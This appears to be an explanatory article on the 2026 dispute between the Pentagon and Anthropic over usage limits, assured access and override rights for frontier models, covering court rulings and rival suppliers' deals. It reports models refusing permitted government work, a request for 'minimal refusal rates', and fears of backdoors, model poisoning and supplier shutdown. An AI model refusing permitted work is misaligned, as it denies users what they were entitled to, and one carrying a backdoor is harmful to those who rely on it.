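# Military dependence on frontier AI models and the demand for assured access and override rights

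## How frontier models reached the armed forces, and the dispute of 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A few private companies train these models and sell access to them. The main ones in the United States are Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). US intelligence and defense agencies have used frontier models since 2024, and by early 2026 they relied on them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations.

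Growing reliance on frontier models has led governments to demand assured access and override rights. Assured access guarantees that a state can keep using a model, or its successors, whatever the company that makes it later decides. An override right lets a state set aside that company's limits on use by contract, by changing the model or by legal compulsion. Both demands led to an open dispute in February and March 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025) broke with Anthropic over two uses of Claude that the company prohibited.

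Claude and its rivals are large language models. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model picks up the patterns in a vast body of text and other data. Whoever holds the finished weights can run the model. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened one of its lawsuits against the government, explains that a model draws its answers from a probability distribution rather than fixed rules, so the same prompt can produce different replies, and some replies are wrong but sound confident. With the right tools, the model can also act for its user by retrieving information, writing and running code, or carrying out open-ended tasks with little supervision. Governments are particularly interested in this ability, which Anthropic says carries more risk than a chatbot does.

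### From the supplier to a classified network

Anthropic, the supplier that trains and licenses Claude, brought the model onto classified networks through a partnership with Amazon Web Services and Palantir, announced in November 2024. Amazon Web Services provided the cloud computing infrastructure. Palantir, the platform contractor, built Claude into a system that defense and intelligence staff could use on their own data. According to the news report *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, Palantir's system had accreditation at Impact Level 6. That is the Pentagon grade for cloud systems holding information up to "secret", one step below top secret.

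Anthropic decides how to train the model, which shapes what it knows and tends to refuse. Palantir controls the software around the model, and the Pentagon decides which model to approve and when to replace it. In the August 2026 *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote that after Anthropic delivers a new Claude model, cloud providers and the Pentagon always test its security and evaluate its behavior before it goes into operational use. The evaluators give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its behavior with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise this work, but it responds to feedback and requests.

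According to sworn declarations from Anthropic's side, which the government did not rebut in that court, once Claude is deployed Anthropic cannot alter it, switch it off or see what users type into it. Anthropic also cannot patch the model the way a software company patches a program, because changing it means training a replacement. If the declarations are right, a supplier has most of its influence before delivery, and a state that wants the model to behave differently has to get that from the next version or retrain the model itself.

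### Three layers of restraint

Lin's order also describes three layers of protection in the commercial version of Claude. Not all of them carry over to Claude Gov, the models that Anthropic built for national security users and the Pentagon has used since March 2025.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, and the model refuses some requests as a result | Present, but the model is less prone to refuse, for example when a user handles classified documents or analyzes threats |
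| Real-time safeguards | Software detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | A monitor records risk scores for prompts; it cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
| Usage policy | Users agree to a list of forbidden uses | A shorter list, which permits foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection but forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare |

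In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the commercial model and found that it refused some prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's work. This kind of refusal is a technical obstacle that results from how the supplier trained the model, so users run into it even when the contract allows the request.

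The usage policy, by contrast, is a contractual list of uses that the supplier forbids. Lin called the policy on the Pentagon's Claude "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and no direct view of what the military did with the model. An officer who used Claude for a forbidden purpose might have put a contractor in breach without Anthropic seeing it. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over this policy in 2026.

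### Six demands, from weakest to strongest

Governments can ask a supplier for more or less. The first three demands below concern assured access, and the last three are override rights.

1. Priority service. The supplier gives the state its newest models promptly, or serves it ahead of other customers. In the AI strategy that the Department of War (2026) issued in January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to arrange for the latest models to be in service within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion in buying them.

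2. Guaranteed continuity. The supplier gives up the power to withdraw or weaken a model in use. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered agencies to ensure that no company or adversary could block, disable or degrade an AI system that personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies are to secure this "through contractual clauses or other means", to take models from several suppliers, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year.

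3. Possession of the weights. The state holds its own copy of the model and can run it without the supplier. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, offers this to every state. For a closed model the supplier has to hand the weights over.

4. An "any lawful use" term. The supplier agrees by contract that the government may use the model for every purpose the law permits. The wording varies ("all lawful uses", "all lawful purposes"), but in each version the usage policy stops adding anything to the law.

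5. A model altered to refuse less. Permission on paper does not remove a refusal that training has put into the weights, so a state may also ask for a different model. The Pentagon did: according to contract documents that The Intercept (2026) obtained, it asked OpenAI for a special version with "minimal refusal rates". Claude Gov is a milder case of the same thing.

6. Legal compulsion. The state orders the supplier to provide the model on the state's terms, whether or not the supplier agrees. The law that US officials had in mind was the Defense Production Act, a statute of 1950 that gives the president powers over private industry for national defense.

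The list is ranked by how much the supplier gives up, and a state can have a stronger item without a weaker one. An "any lawful use" term gives a state little assurance if the supplier may end the service next month. A state can also hold a copy that nobody can switch off and still be bound by its license. The Pentagon was close to this second position with Claude at the start of 2026. According to Lin, Anthropic could not reach the deployed model, and its terms allowed most military work. The Pentagon did not have permission for two uses or any assurance about future models.

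### The dispute, from first use to the removal order

Relations between the Pentagon and Anthropic were good for more than the first year. The Pentagon's Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and the company's usage policy already banned mass surveillance and autonomous warfare at the time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the Pentagon had identified Anthropic as a possible supply chain risk before March 2026.

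On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, but the Pentagon had not committed to spending that much. The four companies were to develop "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a series of steps rather than only answering questions. The office also said it was embedding models in existing military data platforms, including the Maven Smart System, which the armed forces use for intelligence and targeting.

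*Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) noted that the public notice specified no missions, although the Pentagon had earlier expressed interest in intelligence analysis, campaigning, logistics and data collection. Anthropic described its own award as a two-year prototype agreement, under which it would look for the most valuable uses and build working prototypes fine-tuned on Pentagon data. More details emerged in September 2026, when The Intercept (2026) published *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, based on over 400 pages of contract paperwork, many of them heavily redacted, that it had obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. One of the duties it quoted was "risk forecasting", which required the companies supplying the models to also help the Pentagon anticipate the dangers of the next generation of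 models.

The dispute began over GenAI.mil, a portal through which more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors can use commercial models for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Gemini, and officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would follow (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). In talks that had started that fall about adding Claude, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to give up its usage policy on the portal and accept "all lawful uses". Later in the year, according to Anthropic, the Pentagon extended this request to every present and future deployment of Claude, including the classified systems where the model was already in use.

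Anthropic accepted most of this but would not give up two exclusions, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei wrote that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not safe for either use, and he offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The two men disagree about how exceptions would have worked. Michael later declared that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time for permission to cross one of its red lines. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy.

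On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the Pentagon's negotiating position a general rule. In the January strategy he directed the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The reasoning was that the law and the chain of command should decide how the military fights, not a company. He also told program managers to design systems so that one component could quickly replace another.

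That precaution had not yet taken effect on the military's classified systems. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reported on 19 February that Claude was the only model available on those systems, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok were available on unclassified ones. By then the dispute was public and heated. Officials told Axios that it was unworkable to argue individual uses with Anthropic, before or after the fact. The use of Claude in the raid on Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan leader, had worsened the dispute. The Pentagon claimed that an Anthropic executive had raised concerns about that use afterward, which Anthropic denied.

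Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, whose account went undisputed in court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had many other suppliers and that none of them would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, to accept "all lawful uses". If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a product or company from its systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

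Compulsion would have given the Pentagon both access and override, while designation would have ended its access to the model. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called the two threats "inherently contradictory" on 26 February, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats its product as essential. He refused the demand. He also defined the weapons exclusion more narrowly than much of the press coverage did. It covered weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely when selecting and engaging targets, not the partially autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine. If the Pentagon dropped Claude, Anthropic would keep its models available on the terms it had proposed for as long as the transition required.

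At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, Trump announced on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month grace period for agencies such as the Pentagon. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in that period. At 5:14 p.m. Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and ordered the company's designation. He said no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic, but that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Within hours OpenAI announced a deal for classified work, and other suppliers reached agreements later in the spring.

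The formal paperwork came after the announcement. In a four-page memorandum completed on 2 March, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a war, and cited the company's insistence on its terms and its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter the next day. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that the Pentagon also relied on a second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Negotiations were still under way on the morning of 4 March, when Michael sent Amodei new contract language with the comment that "we are very close here".

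The designation was narrower than Hegseth's post. It excluded Anthropic from procurements involving national security systems but did not affect a contractor's unrelated business. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported that Microsoft's lawyers read it that way and that Microsoft would keep working with Anthropic outside defense. Lockheed Martin said it would look to other suppliers and expected little disruption, because it did not depend on a single supplier for any part of its work. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

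Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, signed the order telling military leaders to remove Claude. The court record dates it 5 March, while CBS News, which obtained a copy, gives 6 March in *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Commanders had 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, ballistic missile defense and cyber warfare, and contractors had the same period to stop using them on Pentagon work. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026), the deadline moved from 27 August, six months after Hegseth's post, to 2 September under the March memorandum, and then to 29 September under a nearly identical memorandum of 2 April, from which Davies had dropped the words "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Even listing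 where Claude was in use was hard, because software companies build on one another's products and a user may not know that an application relies on Claude.

A unit could keep using Claude beyond the deadline only if Davies approved an application that included a plan for managing the risk. According to Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026), she would consider exemptions only "in rare and extraordinary circumstances", for mission-critical work in direct support of national security operations "where no viable alternative exists".

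## The case for assured access and override

Hegseth, Michael and Trump defended the Pentagon's demands mainly as a question of who commands the armed forces. Michael warned that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options (Lazarus, 2026, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official*). The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

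None of them set the case out step by step, but their statements fit together into one argument:

1. Elected leaders, and the officers who answer to them, command the armed forces.
2. A supplier that can limit a capability the military cannot do without gains a share in that command.
3. The proper limits on military force are laws, which public bodies make and review.
4. Uncertainty about whether a tool will work in combat costs lives.
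5. The state must therefore have the tool for every lawful purpose, and must be sure of keeping it.

The demand for an override right rests mostly on arguments about command and law, while the demand for assured access rests mostly on uncertainty in combat. A person could accept one demand without the other. For example, if a supplier promised never to withdraw its model but still prohibited two uses, that would address most of the concern about combat without addressing the concern about command.

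### Command and law

Hegseth wrote in his statement of 27 February that "the Commander-in-Chief and the American people alone" would determine the destiny of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California reproduced the statement in its August order. The argument is about accountability, because voters can remove a president, Congress can question a secretary of defense and cut the budget, and a court-martial can try an officer, but the public has no such power over the chief executive of a software company.

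Anthropic agrees that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", as Amodei wrote on 26 February. The two sides disagree about whether a contract that forbids certain uses gives the seller a share in command. A seller that rules out some uses in advance might seem only to have set the terms of a sale.

In his memorandum of 2 March, Michael gave the Pentagon's answer, describing a risk that grew in stages. He wrote that Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", then asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain", then turned hostile in the press, and that its leaders had also questioned the use of Claude during active operations. The complaint about the press adds nothing to the case. The approval role matters most, because if a commander can get an exception only by calling the supplier, someone at the company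 decides during an operation what the military may do. The district court found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any say beyond its usage policy. But the objection would remain even if commanders could not request exceptions, because they would then have even fewer options.

The case for assured access and override depends largely on the military being unable to do without the tool. A commander with three equivalent models loses little when one supplier forbids a use, since the other two remain. Ma (2026), in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’*, quotes Michael as wanting every supplier on "the same exact terms because I need redundancy". His plan needs identical terms because a backup model with its own forbidden uses cannot replace the first one everywhere.

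Supporters also object to what a supplier puts into a model through training. In the Department of War's January strategy, Hegseth ruled out models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers, and gave officials 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying models. Anthropic trains Claude to follow written principles it calls a constitution. In March, Michael said on a podcast that he did not want Lockheed Martin designing weapons with a model that had a "policy bias" from that constitution and from Anthropic's culture and people, Semafor reported. He said Boeing was welcome to use it for commercial jets.

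The worry about values has some merit. Amodei has written that Claude's training gives it an "identity, character, values, and personality". Judge Gregory Katsas quoted those words in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit's September ruling in the government's favor. But every supplier's training gives its model some dispositions, and a model that refuses very little also reflects a choice. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The worry is therefore a reason to make the same demands of every supplier, but a poor reason to single out Anthropic.

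Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". Supporters want a single set of limits on force that binds every commander and that the public can change through its representatives. If each supplier adds its own rules, what a unit may do depends on which model it has, and can change when a company revises its policy. After the August ruling, Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at AFPI, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that the terms of war should be set by "those most accountable to the American people and not by profit-seeking corporations".

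However, "lawful" is a looser standard than "permitted under the Pentagon's current rules". In the January strategy, Hegseth also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. He listed testing, certification and contracting among the areas where such requirements slow things down. The Pentagon can therefore remove a safeguard that exists only as its own policy, and an "any lawful use" term would not prevent this.

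### Uncertainty in combat

Michael traced his alarm to the raid on Maduro. Afterward, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the operation had used Anthropic's model. Anthropic has called the inquiry routine, but according to Ma, the Pentagon and Palantir saw it as a possible threat to their access. Michael recalled wondering what would happen if "some refusal happened for the next fight like this one" and left troops at risk. He went to Hegseth, and the department's leaders realized how much they depended on one software provider with no alternative. In his memorandum, Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes this passage from the appeals court's opinion.

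Such doubt does harm even if the supplier never acts on its objections. A planner who is unsure of a tool has to keep a second method ready and train people to use it, or leave the tool out of the plan. Thayer argued that a supplier's ability to withhold, alter or condition access creates operational risk "even without an intent to sabotage". Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to the use of its model in the raid, and Michael has identified no step that the company took to stop it. Supporters are not much reassured by this, because planners need to know whether they can rely on the tool in future operations.

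In the January strategy, Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He told his department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not reliably do what people intend. Someone who accepts that ranking will see months of bargaining over particular uses as a danger in itself.

The same premise can also support caution. People also die when a weapon behaves unpredictably, and Amodei gave unreliability as his reason for excluding autonomous warfare. Supporters reply by asking whose judgment should prevail. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Lin summarized the Pentagon's position as being that the department, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. The practical argument for this is that the supplier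 knows how often a model fails, but the commander also knows what happens to the troops if they go without it. This argument is weaker if the commander lacks the supplier's knowledge of the failures or discounts it.

### A right to decline or a duty to supply

Supporters disagree, sometimes within the same organization, about what a supplier may do if it dislikes the terms. Thayer took a moderate position, saying that a company "may criticize the government and decline its business" but cannot reasonably expect a place inside military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

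Almost no one opposes this as a policy for buying software. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and Amodei had offered to help it move to another supplier. The lawsuits concern the penalties the government added when it stopped buying.

The moderate version is less clear about a supplier that wants to leave after the military has come to rely on it. O'Neill (2026), AFPI's chief legal affairs officer, took a stricter position in April, saying in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case* that a company that builds world-changing technology and sells it for defense has no right afterward to say when the country can use it. Taken literally, this would bar a supplier from leaving as well as from attaching conditions.

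The strong version of the case holds that the state may compel a supplier. Hegseth threatened to do so on 24 February, when he raised the Defense Production Act. Three days later he wrote that the Pentagon "must have full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose. Trump's threat to punish the company if it was unhelpful during the phase-out rested on the same idea.

The strong version follows fairly directly from the argument about command. If the power to limit a critical tool is a share in command, the power to withdraw it is a larger share. Anthropic's two exclusions removed two options, but if it had withdrawn while Claude was the only model on classified systems, it would have removed every use of a frontier model there. The moderate version would have allowed that withdrawal. Someone who fully accepts the argument therefore has a reason to support compulsion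 whenever the military has no substitute. The moderate version is most defensible where several suppliers compete.

Compelling a company to cooperate, though, gives it more motive to tamper with its models, which Michael feared Anthropic might do. A legal order could secure a copy of the current weights, but it is much less certain to secure the best efforts of the engineers who train the next model. Those efforts matter because Hegseth wants each new model in service within 30 days of its release.

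### The comparison with aircraft and munitions

The most intuitive argument for assured access and override compares AI developers to arms manufacturers. A company that builds bombers or artillery shells does not choose the targets, and no air force would want a bomb whose maker had reserved the right to rule out some targets. If a frontier model is another piece of military equipment, its supplier should have no more say over its use than an arms manufacturer has over its weapons.

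The comparison fits a model that the supplier has already delivered. On the evidence before the California court, Anthropic could neither see what the Pentagon did with Claude nor change the model once it was in place, much like a manufacturer whose shells have left the factory. The comparison also applies to reliability. Air forces respect the limits on speed and load that aircraft makers publish, because the makers know their machines, but a commander may order a pilot to exceed them in an emergency. Amodei similarly described his proposed guardrails as based on knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". By this analogy, the supplier should warn and the commander should decide. The analogy is less useful for mass surveillance, where Anthropic objected partly because the law had not kept up with the technology, a problem that flight manuals don't address.

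An air force usually owns its aircraft, whereas the supplier of a closed model normally keeps control of the weights and licenses the model to customers on agreed terms. Supporters cite this difference as a reason for the "any lawful use" clause, which would give the military by contract some of the freedom that comes with ownership.

Frequent replacement of models further weakens the comparison with aircraft. An aircraft can serve for decades in much the same form, but Hegseth wrote that his department "cannot be working off models that are months or years old". With each new version, the supplier decides again how the model will behave. The appeals court's majority relied on the need for new versions when it considered Anthropic's assurance that it had no remote "kill switch". In a passage quoted in Bot Mutiny, it wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in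 amber". The military therefore keeps needing the supplier, which strengthens the case for assured access. However, part of that need comes from the Pentagon's own insistence on the newest models, and a force content with an older copy would be closer to the position of an aircraft owner.

According to the D.C. Circuit, restrictions that Anthropic had trained into Claude stopped it from performing tasks for government users on more than one occasion. Ordinary munitions have no such restrictions, so their buyers don't need an override right. In this respect, comparing AI models to munitions understates the Pentagon's problem. AI models are also harder to inspect. At a hearing in July, Justice Department lawyers called them "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

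Supporters conclude that a military has to trust the maker of an AI model more than the maker of an artillery shell, whichever company supplies the model.

The comparison is weakest for fully autonomous weapons, one of the two uses in dispute. Katsas noted that Claude could be set up to classify an object as a military target, determine that the conditions for attack are met and launch a strike. The model would then select targets according to dispositions its maker had trained into it, which would give the maker more influence over targets than any manufacturer of shells has, even if it didn't want that influence. Supporters can answer that the officer who deploys the weapon remains responsible, as with a sea mine or a homing missile. That settles who takes the blame, but the officer would still rely on the supplier's account of when the model goes wrong.

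### What the position needs to be true

For the argument to hold, three things must be true, the first being that the military really depends on the model. Michael acknowledged that Claude had become "deeply embedded" in the department, partly because other companies had been slower to send engineers to work alongside their customers. Ma reported that the military was still using Claude in the war on Iran after the designation. Yet Trump said of Anthropic's technology that "we don't need it", and Hegseth told Amodei that he had many other suppliers. If they were right, Anthropic had only a small share in command, and the case for compelling it was weak.

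The case for assured access also depends on interruption being possible. Michael feared a wartime shutdown or tampering, and his memorandum also raised the possibility of hidden backdoors. On the podcast he added that a rogue developer might "poison the model". In the California case, the government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model. That leaves refusals already in the weights and changes in the next version as the more plausible dangers.

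Finally, law has to be a sufficient limit once the supplier's limits are gone. Statutes must cover what frontier models make possible, and public bodies must be willing to enforce them in wartime. Amodei disputes that the statutes are adequate for domestic surveillance. Judges can also be reluctant to intervene in wartime. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation, it warned against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That case concerned buying a model, but a court that defers on procurement in wartime may well defer on how the military uses models too.

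## The case for limits set by suppliers

Anthropic gave three reasons for refusing to license Claude for two kinds of use. It said that Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, that the law had not caught up with AI's effect on surveillance, and that a company may decline to sell its product for some purposes. These reasons differ in how long they would justify a limit. A limit based on reliability should end when the model becomes good enough, and one based on a gap in the law should end when Congress fills the gap. Freedom of contract would let a company keep a limit for as long as it likes, without having to convince anyone else of its reasons.

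### What Anthropic permitted and refused

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded that the armed forces could already use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. Amodei said in his statement of 26 February that Claude was also being used for modeling and simulation.

Anthropic refused only mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei said the company supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work. He did not reject autonomous weapons in principle, writing that even fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense", and he offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable. He said the Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

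### Reliability

Language models can behave unpredictably, and a fully autonomous weapon that relied on one could take actions nobody can undo. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit, states that an error by Claude could contribute to the deaths of American troops or civilians. Amodei had presented the limits to Michael as findings about a product, not as "second-guessing" the Pentagon's expertise in running operations.

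Anthropic cannot see what a deployed model does or correct it, so the contract is its last opportunity to keep the model out of a job it considers the model unfit for. Supporters of the Pentagon think a supplier should give its warning and leave the decision to the commander, but Anthropic could not follow that warning with a repair. A commander can also accept a risk on behalf of the troops, but civilians near the target share that risk and have no part in the decision.

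It is harder to show that the supplier should be the judge. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products. She wants independent assessment instead. In The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), she also objected to private corporations making decisions about warfare that belong to states. That objection applies both to suppliers that set limits and to those that drop them. Still, a company goes against its immediate interest when it calls its product unfit for a use its customer wants, so its judgment deserves more trust than an assurance that the product is safe.

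### Gaps in the law

In his argument about surveillance, Amodei wrote that current law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. A single record usually reveals little, and assembling thousands of them into a portrait of one person used to take too much work for any agency to do it for everybody. A frontier model can do it automatically and at massive scale. The result resembles the kind of surveillance that warrants exist to control, even though each purchase is lawful.

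An "any lawful use" term would therefore permit something legislators had not considered when they wrote the law. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He added in his public statement that the intelligence agencies had acknowledged privacy concerns about buying such data, and that members of both parties in Congress opposed the practice.

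Anthropic worried about reliability here too. It thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended, which could lead an agency to break its own rules without anyone deciding to.

A supplier's refusal binds only its own customers, so an agency can still legally buy the data and analyze it with another company's model. This is a reply to the objection that Congress should close the gap, and that a company closing it by contract makes policy nobody voted for. The refusal keeps one tool out of the practice while Congress decides.

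It is also unclear how much the Pentagon would have given up. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reports from the company's own negotiations that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it. If so, Anthropic's ban on that use would have restricted the Pentagon very little in practice, and the dispute over it was mainly about who sets the terms.

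### Freedom of contract

Anthropic argues in its brief that if the company and the Pentagon cannot agree on how to work together, "then they should not work together". Its lawyers wrote that the Pentagon can ordinarily part with a supplier by ending a contract for its own convenience, negotiating with a prime contractor to remove a subcontractor, or declining to award the next contract.

Four trade associations made a commercial version of this argument in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). Since 1994, they wrote, Congress has required federal agencies to buy commercially available technology as far as practicable, partly to avoid the cost and delay of developing their own. Companies normally sell such products on commercial terms, and the government adds clauses that the law requires or that fit standard commercial practice.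 On this view, a usage policy is one of the seller's terms. The associations argued that if an agency can turn a dispute over terms into a finding that the seller endangers national security, technology companies will reconsider whether government business is worth the risk. CCIA, one of the four associations, objected in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court's September ruling widened what counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

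Former secretaries of the armed services, retired senior officers, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity filed in support of Anthropic's request to suspend the designation. In the California case, 38 employees of AI companies argued that the government's actions threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for catastrophic misuse.

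People who had run the armed forces and staff at Anthropic's competitors backed the company, but opposing the penalty does not mean they endorsed the two limits. A retired general could think that the Pentagon should insist on being free to use a model for any lawful purpose and still object to treating an American company as a saboteur.

Freedom of contract also doesn't establish whether a limit is wise, because it protects suppliers that attach foolish conditions as much as those that attach none.

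### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI signed its agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day of Hegseth's deadline. It said it had kept the same two exclusions as Anthropic and added a third covering high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

However, the contract language it published starts by allowing the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes". The language also bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and from carrying out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" a list of existing laws and directives. These limits largely follow the law and the Pentagon's own rules, whereas Anthropic's two exclusions applied regardless of the law.

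OpenAI relies more on safeguards outside the wording:

- It provides the model only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as the hardware inside a drone.
- It runs and updates its own safety software, including classifiers that check whether anyone is crossing its red lines.
- Its security-cleared engineers work with the government, and its safety researchers stay involved.
- It can terminate the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms.

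OpenAI also says that it will not supply a model without guardrails, and both it and the Pentagon deny that the final contract contains the "minimal refusal rates" wording. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it has more technical control over a running system than Anthropic had, which is odd given that the Pentagon had objected to a supplier's influence over operations. Keeping the model in the cloud may protect less than OpenAI suggests. The company argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, but a weapon with a dependable data link might take instructions from a model in the cloud.

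After criticism of the published terms, OpenAI announced additional clauses on 2 March. They forbid intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including "deliberate tracking" through commercially acquired personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. The revision addressed Amodei's example of purchased records, which suggests that the promise of lawful use had not settled the matter. Because the clauses are limited by the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", they still do not cover unintended collection, the other danger Anthropic had raised.

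In March, The Intercept (2026) complained that OpenAI had released only snippets of the contract, so the public had to trust the company, Trump and Hegseth. In September, the same outlet concluded that the wording allows any use the government deems legal. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memorandum published by The Information, though he was writing about a competitor that had just taken his company's customer.

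OpenAI says that its contract holds the Pentagon to the relevant laws and policies as they stood at signing, which would matter a great deal if the Pentagon changed its policies. The published extract gives a date for only one directive, the 2023 rules on autonomy in weapons, and has no sentence that fixes the other laws and policies as they stood at signing. The full contract may contain such a sentence, but the government redacted the entire "System Oversight" section in the version that The Intercept obtained.

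OpenAI has maintained its account since then. A spokesman told The Intercept in September that the signed agreement reflects all three exclusions. In November, Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a Pentagon veteran was now in charge of the company's limits on military AI.

### What xAI and Google accepted

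xAI had agreed to the "all lawful use" standard for Grok on classified systems before OpenAI signed, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026). Jeremy Lewin, a senior US official, said that xAI and OpenAI had both accepted contracts that cite existing legal authorities and include agreed safety mechanisms. In remarks quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department*, he called this the compromise that Anthropic "was offered, and rejected". If he is right, Anthropic could have had some safeguards, provided it gave up limits that went further than the law.

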